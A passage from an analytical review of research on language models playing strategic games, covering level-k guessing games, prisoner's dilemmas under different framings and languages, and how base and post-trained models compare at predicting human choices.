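Manning and Horton chose the weights to match 108 students, so the 47 percent weight on levels 1 to 3 doesn't measure the share of such players in GPT-4o's training text. Different students would have led to different weights, even with the same training text.

The weights don't uniquely describe the students either, because a group of players who each vary their choices can make the same choices overall as a mixture of players who each stick to one. Most of Manning and Horton's weight went to instructions that tell the player to vary, so we can't tell from their result how many types of student there were. They note that many prompts can produce the same behavior.

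To estimate the mixture inside a model, researchers would have to find the weights on the instructions that best fit the model's unprompted play. For GPT-4o in the 11–20 game, nearly all the weight would go to whichever instruction most reliably leads to 19. These weights would not reveal the pretraining mixture, because GPT-4o is a post-trained assistant. A cleaner test would be to train a base model on game records with known proportions of several types of player, then check whether the fitted weights match those proportions.

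The ability to follow the instructions also comes partly from post-training. A model that had never read about level-2 players could in principle act as one by following the definition in the prompt. The large experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In many of the 1,500 games, it isn't obvious what a level-0 player would choose, and Manning and Horton found no mechanical rule for deciding this. GPT-4o had to supply a starting point itself, and its choices still predicted people's moves better than chance. It had therefore probably learned something about how people approach unfamiliar games, though the experiment can't show whether it learned this in pretraining or post-training.

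The large experiment also doesn't show how much the fitted weights contributed to this success, because none of its benchmarks used the same ten instructions with equal weights. If equal weights predicted people's moves just as well, the success would come from the instructions and how GPT-4o follows them, and fitting the weights to the students would hardly matter.

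## Context that implies a type of player

A prompt can change which player a model imitates without describing that player. A story about two allied governments drafting a treaty suggests different people from a story about two rival football clubs, even if the payoffs are the same. In the mixture formula, such details change the starting weights of the types. They can also change what a single type does, because most people treat an ally differently from an enemy. If a new context changes a model's move, the model may be imitating a different player, or the same player with a different opinion of the opponent.

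### One dilemma in many stories

Lorè and Heydari (2024) placed several games in five different situations and always showed the models the payoffs. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) reviews the study and reports that GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the situation and reasoned little about strategy. GPT-4 reasoned mainly from the payoffs but oversimplified the differences between games. Llama 2 understood the games in more detail, though the situation still affected its choices.

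Robinson and Burden left the payoff table out of their stories because such a table signals to a model that it is playing a game. They had Llama 3.3 70B write stories in which two parties face a single-round prisoner's dilemma. It wrote 100 stories for each combination of relationship (allies, enemies or neutral), world (real or imaginary) and topic (one of ten), for a total of 6,000. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 then chose a move in each story twice, with the labels A and B swapped the second time.

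GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72 percent of cases and with enemies in 44 percent. Llama cooperated in 75 percent of stories about 21st-century global politics, but in only 26 percent of those about sport. Some of the largest effects did not show up in the averages. GPT-4o cooperated 59 percent of the time in both real and imaginary worlds, but with allies in fifth-century politics it cooperated 98 percent of the time in the real world and 37 percent in an imaginary one. Robinson and Burden do not know what caused this difference.

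The stories influenced the choices much more than chance did. If GPT-4o had cooperated at random 59 percent of the time, its two answers to the same story would have differed in 48 percent of cases. They differed in 21 percent, and some of those differences came from a preference for whichever option was labelled A. For the other two models, the two answers differed in 15 percent of cases.

We would expect this if the model inferred from the story who was playing, but imitating a single player who trusts allies more than enemies would also produce it. We also don't know whether people would have made similar choices, because no human subjects read these stories. Robinson and Burden cite a 2020 study by Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, which found that framing affected people's choices in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game. An experimenter could test whether a model shows the same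 difference. If it responded equally to framing in both games, it would not be imitating those subjects.

The stories may also have changed the game. In one example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank can each choose strict or flexible loan terms. If only one of them chooses flexible terms, it gets a "short-term" gain in reputation or influence, and if both choose strict terms, they achieve moderate success. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects alone must do better than if both players cooperate, but a reader could easily prefer moderate success to a short-term gain. A player with that preference has good reason to cooperate if its partner is likely to cooperate too.

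### The language of the prompt

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, had four models play ten-round games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, using machine translations corrected by native speakers. In the prisoner's dilemma, players received penalties, so a low total indicates cooperation. Penalties were generally lowest in English, especially for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's model, and were high in Mandarin and Vietnamese, especially for Mistral Large. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, all four models cooperated more in French than in the other languages.

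In a follow-up, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) compared English with Vietnamese and found that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

A mixture of players could produce these differences, since Vietnamese text comes from different writers and describes different situations than text in other languages. But the models also have much less training text in some languages, so they may understand the rules less well. Even careful translations can make a word such as "penalty" sound more or less severe. Neither study includes human players, so we can't tell whether the differences between languages resemble those between the people who speak them. Every agent's prompt in *FAIRGAME* also included a personality, either "cooperative" or "selfish", so the study does not show how language affects a player with no description.

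Researchers could separate these explanations by having bilingual people play the same translated games and checking that the models can state the payoffs correctly in each language. If a model understands the game equally well in both languages and its play shifts as the bilinguals' play does, poor comprehension would no longer plausibly explain the shift.

### Disguised games

A model that repeats a textbook answer should play differently when it does not recognize the game. Buscemi and colleagues rewrote the prisoner's dilemma as a story about survivors of a plane crash who decide whether to hunt together, and replaced the numbers with consequences such as starvation. Cooperation remained high, but when the researchers asked the models about the story, they identified it as a prisoner's dilemma. The test therefore could not rule out recall. (The article also reports that most of its ordinary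 prisoner's dilemmas favored defection, so it is unclear how high "high" was.)

The models Robinson and Burden tested often recognized the prisoner's dilemma too. But when a model named the dilemma in its explanation, its choices varied as much from story to story as when it didn't. This counts against the simplest version of textbook recall, in which a model that recognizes the dilemma defects because that is the textbook answer.

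In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) disguised the guessing game as a television show. Each contestant puts 0 to 100 stones into a pot, and the one closest to a given fraction of the average advances to the next round. In the version based on Nagel's students, where the fraction is two thirds, the disguise changed the average guesses of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by less than 2 points. Llama 4 Maverick, which already guessed very low, now guessed 0 every time in 10 of the 16 versions of the game. If the famous wording had made Llama recall the equilibrium, the disguise should have raised its guesses. But the new wording keeps the arithmetic that makes the game famous, so the models may have recognized the game anyway.

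### Guessing against people and against other AIs

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play the guessing game against opponents described as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for 4,200 trials in total. Kim prompted the models to think step by step and give a guess that would maximize their chance of winning.

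Kim classified 21 of the models as distinguishing between opponents. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both groups of AIs. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a median of 0 against AIs. Others adjusted less. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median, for example, fell from 20 against humans to 9 against other AIs and 7.5 against AIs like itself. Among the remaining seven models, GPT-3.5 Turbo's median was 50 against everyone, and GPT-4.1 nano's was always 0.

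The 21 models could be imitating the same competent player with different beliefs about the opponents, rather than a student in one case and a game theorist in the other. First-round averages among students are often around 30 to 35, and two thirds of that is 20 to 23, so a guess of 20 is close to the best reply to such a group. The same player would guess 0 if they expected AIs to play the equilibrium.

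A guess of 0 isn't necessarily the best reply to real AIs, though. If each of Kim's 28 models entered its average guess against other AIs, the overall average would be 8.6 and the target 5.8, so a guess of 6 would do better than 0. If only the twelve models with a median of 0 entered, the target would be about 1. The models that wrote 0 may have overestimated the others, or the mention of AI may have led them to the textbook solution without estimating what the others would do.

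### A wider range of opponents

Alekseenko and colleagues varied the opponents more finely, using 16 versions of the guessing game that match earlier experiments with people. Five models answered each version 50 times at temperature 1. Because the original experiments recorded what people did, we can calculate the best reply in several versions. If there are n players, the others average m and the target is a fraction p of the overall average, the guess that hits the target exactly is

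x = p(n − 1)m / (n − p)

For 18 players and a fraction of two thirds, this is about 0.65 × m. The table compares this best reply with the models' average guesses.

| Described opponents | People's average | Best reply | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates from various faculties | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
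| First-year undergraduates | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models play differently from people and are generally more sophisticated, because their guesses are usually lower than the human averages. Comparing the guesses with the best reply to each group gives a more mixed result. Against undergraduates from various faculties, GPT-4o guessed almost 15 points below the students' average, but only 2 points below the best reply. Against the conference audience, it guessed about 8 points above the best reply. Llama's guesses of 2.8 and 0.7 are close to the equilibrium but would have done badly against either group.

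All five models guessed higher against the first-year students than against the undergraduates from various faculties, although the first-year students had guessed lower. One likely reason is that the first-year students were described as having no training in game theory, at least in the description the article gives for the two-player game. The models seem to have responded to the level of skill this implied. If they had recalled the published averages and best-responded to them, they would have guessed lower against the first-year students.

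The prompt makes it hard to tell whether the models changed how they predicted opponents would play or which player they imitated. It describes the opponents and then places the model in the same group, with "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education". A lower guess against game theorists could therefore come from predicting lower guesses by others or from imitating a game theorist.

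In a further check, the researchers gave the model an explicit persona. When the opponents were angry, for example, the prompt described the model as angry too. Most average guesses changed by only a few points, but this doesn't settle the question either, because the original prompt had already placed the model in the same group as its opponents. The researchers never described an angry player facing calm opponents, or the reverse.

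A model's ability to respond to such descriptions may depend on its size. In a separate test of other Llama models, the 8-billion-parameter version guessed 43 against first-year students and 56 against the conference audience, though its guess should have been lower against the conference audience. The 405-billion-parameter version guessed 29 and 12, respectively.

### When beliefs should not matter

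In the two-player guessing game, a competent player doesn't need to know anything about the opponent. The target is two thirds of the average of the two guesses, which is always closer to the lower guess. If the guesses are 0 and 50, the target is 16.7, and 0 wins. Writing 0 therefore never does worse than writing any other number, whatever the opponent writes.

All five models still changed their guesses depending on the opponent. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 22.6 against first-year students and 5.5 against an audience at conferences on economics or the psychology of decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 21.7 and 13.9, respectively. GPT-4o classified the 500 explanations that the models gave in these two versions and found none that showed that 0 is best against every opponent.

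A competent player with changing beliefs can't explain the result here, because that player would write 0 both times. People make the same mistake as the models, and in the original experiment only 10 percent of the students and 37 percent of the conference audience wrote 0. A model that imitated a student in one case and a conference participant in the other would therefore guess lower in the second, as these models did. But the models might also have imitated one mistaken player who reasons as if there were many opponents. This player takes two thirds of the number they expect the opponent to write, so their guess changes whenever that number does.

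### Separating beliefs from types

An experimenter can remove the influence of beliefs by telling the model what the other players guessed. Suppose a prompt describes 17 opponents as students and gives their average guess as 30, which makes the best guess 19.6. The experimenter then changes "students" to "game theorists" but keeps the average at 30. A competent player would still guess 19 or 20. If the model's guess falls, the label must have affected something other than its estimate of the opponents' numbers.

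*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* includes a task in which human subjects knew their eight opponents' numbers and had a calculator. Of the 72 subjects, 59 found the best reply. The same task would show whether a model can do the calculation at all.

Subjects in the study also predicted other people's guesses in a two-player game. An experimenter could ask a model for such predictions under each description of the opponents, in separate conversations, and compare them with its guesses in a game with many players. If the model predicts an average of 33 and guesses 22 against humans, but predicts 6 and guesses 4 against AIs, a single player with different beliefs about humans and AIs would explain both results. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because only 17 of the 72 subjects made choices plausibly consistent with their own predictions,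 and a model that imitated them well would be inconsistent too.

Even these tests leave a difficulty specific to the guessing game. Level-k types differ only in what they believe about others, so a level-1 player who starts to expect level-1 opponents has become a level-2 player. To separate the two explanations, a type has to include something else, such as generosity. After a game against described opponents, the experimenter could ask the same player to divide money with an unrelated stranger. A new belief about game theorists gives the player no reason to be less generous to the stranger. If the gift changes with the description of the earlier opponents, the context has probably changed which player the model imitates. (People's moods can also carry over from one task to another, so human subjects should take the same test.)

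### Do these guesses show self-awareness?

Kim interprets the pattern as self-awareness, by which he means an ability to adjust one's strategy to the type of opponent, not conscious experience. He also concludes that the 21 models consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and AIs more rational than people.

However, people adjust their guesses in the same direction. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, the average guess in a three-player game was 29 against other people and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, and the share who wrote 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 percent. Practice may account for some of the fall, because everyone played against people first. But the subjects weren't AIs, so a lower guess against AIs doesn't require a player to recognize itself as one. It requires only an opinion about AIs. (The opinion was wrong in this case,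 since both chatbots had written 50.)

The comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is the one that bears on self-awareness. Across the 21 models, the median guess was on average 15.6 points lower against other AIs than against humans. Adding "like you" lowered it by only another 1.2 points. Thirteen of the 21 models had the same median with or without "like you". Kim points out that twelve of these were already at 0, the lowest possible guess, and finds that their average guesses usually fell slightly.

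The words "like you" could have this small effect without any self-model. They may suggest that the opponents are skilled or all reason in the same way. Prompts that mention "humans like you" or name a different company's model would help test this. If those phrases lower the guesses just as much, the effect doesn't depend on the model recognizing itself.

Kim's classification also depends on very small differences. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a median of 16 against humans and 10 against other AIs, a statistically clear difference. It still counts as lacking self-awareness because its median against AIs like itself was 10.5, half a point higher than against other AIs.

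A model's guess of 20 against humans doesn't show condescension, because a student who expected classmates to average 30 would also guess 20.

### Past moves in the prompt

A record of earlier rounds gives a model information about its own player as well as the opponents. In Economics and Business Review (2025), Siting Estee Lu analyzes repeated guessing games between nine older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The highest allowed guess was drawn at random from 0 to 1,000, and the models saw the results of up to three earlier rounds. In the first round they played at levels 0 to 1, lower than typical human subjects do. Over six rounds, most models moved their guesses towards 0, as people do.

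The models may have learned from the results as Nagel's students did, or they may have just continued a falling series of numbers. An invented record with rising averages, such as 30, 40 and 50, could distinguish these explanations. A model that continues the series would write a number near 60, while one that imitates a typical student would multiply the last average by two thirds once or twice and write 33 or 22.

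In Huynh and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt contains all earlier moves and payoffs. To identify strategies, the researchers trained classifiers on artificial games between players who always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat or use win-stay-lose-shift, some with 5 percent random errors. They then applied the best classifier to ten-round games between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large agents. The strategies it identified differed systematically between models and between English and Vietnamese, and the agents tended to defect more near the end.

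These labels are a poor guide to whether the models play like people. The list omits grim, which many people use, and includes win-stay-lose-shift, which few people do. A model that played grim would be classified as using another strategy or classified with low confidence. A classifier also can't identify a player's strategy from a game in which both players always cooperate.

The article's description of the payoffs is also confusing. It presents them as rewards, which would make Option A the cooperative move, but counts Option A as defection. Counting it as defection is correct if the prompts presented the numbers as penalties, as the original *FAIRGAME* did. If they did not, the classifier reversed cooperation and defection throughout.

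### How much the play varies

When the prompt stays the same, the models' guesses vary much less than people's. In the game based on Nagel's students, the standard deviation of 50 guesses ranged from 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 7.2 for Llama 4 Maverick. The standard deviation was 17.3 among the 72 people who played the three-player version against other people. None of the five models reproduces the variation expected from a population of students.

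Changing the description can have a much larger effect than repeating the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses averaged 24.9 against people with low scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short quiz whose obvious answers are wrong, and 0.4 against people with high scores. GPT-4o mini's average changed far less, from 23.9 to 19.4. Gemini can therefore produce a wide range of human guesses, but it produces only a narrow part of that range for each prompt.

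Kim found that some models varied more, with repeated answers that formed two groups, one at 0 and one higher. GPT-4.1, for example, had a median of 0 against other AIs but an average of 5.1. A mixture of equilibrium players and shallower reasoners would produce two such groups. Each run contained only one guess, so we don't know whether a model that guessed 0 would also have played like a game theorist in another game during the same run.

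Buscemi and colleagues propose several consistency scores that measure how much results vary, including across languages, rounds and repeated games. The scores compare the four models with one another, with the least consistent model set to 1, so they don't show whether any model is more or less consistent than people. The score for repeated games is hard to interpret because its formula uses the variance of all results together, so a model that always cooperates in one situation and always defects in another would look inconsistent.

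The sampling settings differed too. Mistral Large ran at temperature 0.3 and the others at 0.9 or 1. Llama 3.1 405B, which had the most stable play in the prisoner's dilemma, also used a setting that keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 60 percent. With this setting, a model that gives cooperation a probability of 61 percent will always cooperate, so the setting may explain some of Llama's stability.

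A player can follow one strategy consistently and still vary its moves between rounds. A tit-for-tat player, for example, alternates between cooperation and defection when its opponent does. A better measure of consistency would fit a strategy to the first half of each game and test how well it predicts the second half. The opponent would have to defect often enough to tell the strategies apart. Running the same test on people would show whether a model keeps to one strategy as much as a human player does.

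## Predicting human choices before and after post-training

Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of open models to distinguish what models learned from human text and what post-training added. Each pair had a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The models predicted a person's next decision from a game's rules and history, rather than playing the game themselves.

### Games with a history

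The human data contain 10,050 decisions from four kinds of game. For each pair of models, the researchers recorded which model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions.

| Game | Decisions | What the person decides | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | Whether to accept a division of money that loses value each round | 75 | 4 |
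| Persuasion | 3,180 | Whether to buy a product on the seller's word, over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | Whether to accept a price, refuse it or trade with someone else | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | Which of two moves to make, over 10 rounds | 81 | 13 |

(The matrix games are the prisoner's dilemma and the game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places.)

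Base models predicted human choices better than their post-trained versions in 213 of 235 comparisons, but their forecasts were still rough. The best base model reached a correlation of 0.39 to 0.51, depending on the game, though no forecast of single yes-or-no decisions could reach 1. In bargaining, many post-trained models had correlations close to zero, and some were well below it. Meta's Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.35 before post-training and −0.36 after it, so the post-trained version tended to give acceptance a higher probability in cases where people more often refused.

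The prompt format doesn't explain the gap. Base models normally received plain text, and post-trained models received the chat format used in their training. When both received plain text, base models were still the better predictors five times as often as post-trained models, and the ratio was about the same when both received the chat format. The gap also widened with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

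For bargaining and negotiation, the researchers also reworded the instructions in nine ways. Five of these described the person as inexperienced, expert, fair-minded, selfish or guided by gut feeling. None of them closed the gap. With the selfish description, for example, the base model won 100 of 106 comparisons.

Both models in a pair received the same description, but the human decisions they had to predict stayed the same whatever the description said. A model that simulated a selfish player perfectly would poorly predict the decisions of people who are mostly not selfish, so this result doesn't show that the descriptions failed to change the post-trained models' predictions. To test whether post-trained models can still take on a type, researchers would have to compare the predictions made under each description with the decisions of people who fit it.

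### First rounds, single rounds and lotteries

The post-trained models did better before the players had any history with each other. The table shows how many pairs each kind of model won in the first round and in later rounds.

| Game | First round, base : post-trained | Later rounds, base : post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 : 61 | 82 : 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 : 39 | 56 : 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 : 30 | 31 : 8 |

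Only the first-round lead in bargaining is too large to be explained by chance. But the change from the first round to later rounds is large in all three games, and it occurs within the same data.

Shapira and colleagues then tested two kinds of decision with no earlier rounds. On 2,416 single-round games with two moves per player, post-trained models predicted people's choices better than base models in 57 comparisons and worse in 14. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, they did better in 62 and worse in 28. In the single-round games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium probabilities, while the correlation averaged 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models'. The researchers conclude that post-training makes models normative. Such models predict well where people follow theory or act in socially approved ways, but badly where people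 bluff, retaliate or hold a grudge.

The published figures for the single-round games are hard to reconcile. The article's table of individual pairs lists no correlation above 0.16 between any model and people in these games, yet the researchers say they discarded pairs in which both models were below 0.3. If they used the same filter here, no pairs should have been left. Perhaps the table codes the players' choices differently from the main analysis, but the score of 57 to 14 deserves little weight until someone explains the discrepancy. The comparison with Nash equilibrium may be sounder, because it uses human choices only to select the pairs.

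The lottery result depends heavily on the developer. Among the 16 pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models with at least 7 billion parameters, the base model has the higher correlation in 12, the post-trained model has it in 2, and 2 are tied to two decimal places. The post-trained models' overall lead comes from other families, in which some base models hardly predicted people's lottery choices. The correlation for Google's Gemma 7B, for instance, rose from 0.12 to 0.61 after post-training. Post-training may have taught such models to read the problem properly, which is different from making them normative.

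Liu and colleagues found that models overestimate how closely people follow expected value. A model can make this error and still correlate better with human choices than another model does, because correlation does not measure exaggeration.

### How rewards change a mixture

Shapira and colleagues propose a mechanism for the change. In preference training, a reward model learns to score responses as human raters would, and training then raises the language model's average reward while penalizing it for moving away from the base model. Suppose π₀(x) is the base model's probability for a response x, r(x) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

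π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

piKL uses the same rule in Diplomacy, with expected payoff in place of raters' approval. Every response keeps some probability, but responses that raters dislike lose most of theirs if β is small.

The effect on a mixture of strategist types follows directly. If type z has the weight w(z) in the base model and produces the response x with probability p(x | z), its new weight is

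w*(z) ∝ w(z) × Σ_x p(x | z) exp(r(x)/β)

A type gains weight if raters like what it usually does. Each type's own play also shifts towards the moves that raters prefer.

In an invented example, a base model imitates a mix of players. Half use tit-for-tat, 30 percent always defect, 20 percent always cooperate, and nobody makes mistakes. The game has two rounds, and the opponent defects in the first, so a tit-for-tat player cooperates once and then defects. Raters give one point for each cooperative move, so tit-for-tat players earn a reward of 1, players who always defect earn 0, and players who always cooperate earn 2.

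| | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 43% | 25% |
| Always defect | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Always cooperate | 20% | 47% | 73% |
| Cooperation in round 1 | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| Cooperation in round 2 | 20% | 47% | 73% |

At β = 0.5, the model overestimates cooperation by 28 points in the first round and by 53 points in the second. The error grows because most people in this population open with a move that raters like, and those who would retaliate, which raters disapprove of, do so only after the opponent gives them a reason. Post-trained models' predictions likewise get worse after the first round.

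The mechanism can't fully explain the change, though. If raters liked acceptance equally whatever the offer, the reward would multiply the odds of acceptance by the same factor every time. All the probabilities would rise but keep their order, so a correlation of 0.35 could hardly turn into −0.36. Either the raters' approval depends strongly on the offer and the history, or post-training also changed how the model processes the game.

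The formula doesn't explain why post-trained models predict better in some cases either. If a base model gave the true human probabilities, no reweighting could improve its forecasts. In those cases, the base model's probabilities must have been inaccurate, and post-training must have corrected some of the errors.

### Copying, filters and artificial opponents

Base models might also win because they copy more. A model that has learned nothing about retaliation can still predict later moves by repeating what the same player did before, and post-training may weaken this tendency. In the persuasion and matrix games, a rule that always predicts the player's previous move would show how accurate copying alone can be. Copying helps less in bargaining, where an acceptance ends the game, so every earlier decision in the record is a refusal. Base models still won 82 of 86 bargaining comparisons after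 the first round, so copying probably doesn't account for their whole lead.

The ratio of almost ten to one is partly due to the choice of pairs. The researchers discarded pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the decision words or both models predicted poorly. Without these filters, base models won 380 comparisons and lost 100, so the direction of the result holds, but their share of wins falls from 91 percent to about 79 percent. The tiny p-values in the article also depend on the pairs being independent, which they are not, because all the models predicted the same people and 32 of the 120 pairs belong to the Qwen family.

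The comparison could include only open models, because the developers of the leading closed models don't release their base versions. The largest model tested has 72 billion parameters. The human decisions were simple, with two or three options each.

A model that predicts human choices better doesn't necessarily play more like a human. By Kuhn's theorem, a model that gave the right probability for every move after every history would also produce games that look human. But correlation ignores differences in level, so a base model could track when people retaliate and still almost never retaliate when it plays. To test how the models play, researchers would have to sample complete games from the same pairs and compare them with human games.

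The human players' opponents were language models. In the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, the opponent had a name such as Alice, and the website did not identify it as a language model. In the matrix games, participants were told that they might face a person or an artificial agent, and their opponents' moves came from GPT-4.

People may play differently when they suspect their opponent is a machine. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes found that people guessed lower numbers against chatbots than against humans. The difference came mainly from the 12 of 72 subjects with the greatest strategic skill. Subjects who guessed 0 cited the chatbots' reasoning ability and, more surprisingly, their willingness to cooperate.

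If suspecting a machine also moved people in the matrix games closer to equilibrium, this should have helped the post-trained models, but they still predicted people's choices less accurately than the base models did. Behavior in a guessing game is a poor guide to behavior in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player who expects a cooperative machine might either cooperate with it or exploit it. Even players who suspected nothing were responding to language models' offers and messages. Base models may therefore predict how people treat chatbots better than how people treat each other, and only data from games between people can rule this out.

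### The same comparison in conversation

Kang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of seven open models on conversations instead of games. The models had to continue as the human participant in Reddit discussions, chats with AI assistants, and tasks such as planning a trip. Some of these conversations are between people, which avoids part of the problem with artificial opponents.

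One test uses perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token, which is lower for text the model predicts better. If a model has learned the distribution of human replies, its perplexity should be about the same on real replies as on its own, because both are drawn from the same distribution. The base models came close to this. The post-trained models had very low perplexity on their own replies and much higher perplexity on human ones.

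Another measure, MAUVE, compares whole collections of replies and equals 1 when it detects no difference between them. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on the Reddit discussions and on two collections of chats with assistants, while post-trained models scored substantially lower. The base models' replies to the same message also varied more in wording and meaning.

The results were less uniform for what speakers do in each turn, such as making a request or giving information. Most base models matched human sequences of these actions more closely than their post-trained versions did. Qwen2.5 14B was an exception. Its post-trained version was closer to people for single turns and about level with the base model for sequences of three.

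In the trip-planning task, a post-trained model can follow its description and still behave unlike a person. In one example, the simulated traveler had a list of private preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the assistant asked how the traveler was, the human and the base model both said that things were fine. The post-trained model said it was good and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Post-trained models expressed three to seven times as many preferences per turn as people or base models did. By analogy, an assistant told that it is a selfish player might act selfishly at every opportunity, even where a selfish person would wait until doing so benefits them.

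Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context. Under the reward formula, post-training changes the weights of the types, but a strong enough description can change them back. Kang and colleagues cite activation research by Lu and colleagues, who found an "assistant axis" that persists even when the prompt names another persona. Kang and colleagues' own experiments don't distinguish between the two accounts, because they didn't vary how strongly the context pointed to a particular person.

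The format also differed, as the post-trained models were told to simulate a user while the base models continued the transcript. Base models had weaknesses too, sometimes going off topic or losing track of the person's aims in long conversations. Letting the base model write several replies and the post-trained model pick one kept nearly all the variety and followed human sequences more closely than either model alone.

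The difference between conversation and play also matters for the mixture view. Kang and colleagues point out that training text records what people say, not what they do, and that people often don't do what they say they will. They recommend asking a simulated person what they just did instead of what they are going to do. Experimenters could easily try this in games by asking after the choice instead of before it.

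### Models trained to reason

Many recent models are also trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four such models with counterparts that answer directly. Each model played each single-round game 100 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player either keeps 100 points or gives them to a partner, who receives double. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices and the average share given away in the dictator game.

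| Without → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50 → 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47 → 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49 → 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41 → 32 |

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning reduces cooperation. The table supports this for OpenAI's and Google's models, but DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning. The Claude row is the cleanest comparison because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model, while the two models in each of the other rows may differ in more than their reasoning. With reasoning on, Claude's cooperation fell by only 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game.

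A second experiment did hold the model fixed. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 percent of public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33 percent when it first wrote 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also more than halved its cooperation. Writing out reasoning lowered cooperation without any change to the model's parameters, so reinforcement learning for reasoning can't have caused the drop.

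Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar difference in a repeated game. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds and decided how many to put into a common pot. They could also join a group that let members spend tokens to reward or punish one another. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7, and three other models without special reasoning training contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. The reasoning models, all from OpenAI, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6.

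One of these reasoning models, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning settings, with 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The last figure comes from a single run, so the rise may not be real, but the results don't support the idea that models contribute less when they reason more.

Even the models that matched human contributions used rewards and punishments differently. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while all the models rewarded more often than they punished, and GPT-4o practically never punished. The reward formula would predict this if raters dislike retaliation. Li and Shirado's results for GPT-4o also fit. The model paid to punish in 13 percent of runs when a partner had failed to reciprocate its gift, but in 98 percent when someone had taken money from a stranger. Raters might well disapprove of revenge and approve of defending a victim.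 But Gemini 2.0 Flash punished in every run of both games, so preference training doesn't remove retaliation from every model.

### Game theorist or calculator?

Reasoning might make a model less cooperative by changing whom it imitates. Text that compares payoffs step by step often comes from economists, so a model that has written such text may continue as an economist would. In one of Li and Shirado's runs, GPT-4o's last reasoning step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", although it had not been instructed to be selfish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the models' stated reasons, and found that agents whose contributions collapsed cited Nash equilibrium and free-riding far more often than agents who kept cooperating.

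Alternatively, the model may imitate a person who has taken time to think. Li and Shirado took their title from an experiment in which people who decided faster gave more, though researchers still dispute what the result means.

Reasoning could also lead the model to calculate which move has the highest payoff instead of imitating anyone. This is hard to distinguish from imitating a game theorist, who calculates too. The two explanations predict different moves in games where the usual textbook answer is wrong and a selfish calculation clearly identifies the best move.

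Several results suggest that reasoning models calculate their choices rather than repeat textbook answers. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 on a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. All three always cooperated, while models without reasoning did not. The reasoning models also gave more weight to the partner's strategy in a repeated dilemma. A model that only repeated "defect" from a textbook would have done neither. The harmony test used one run per model in each condition, but the result was the same in every condition.

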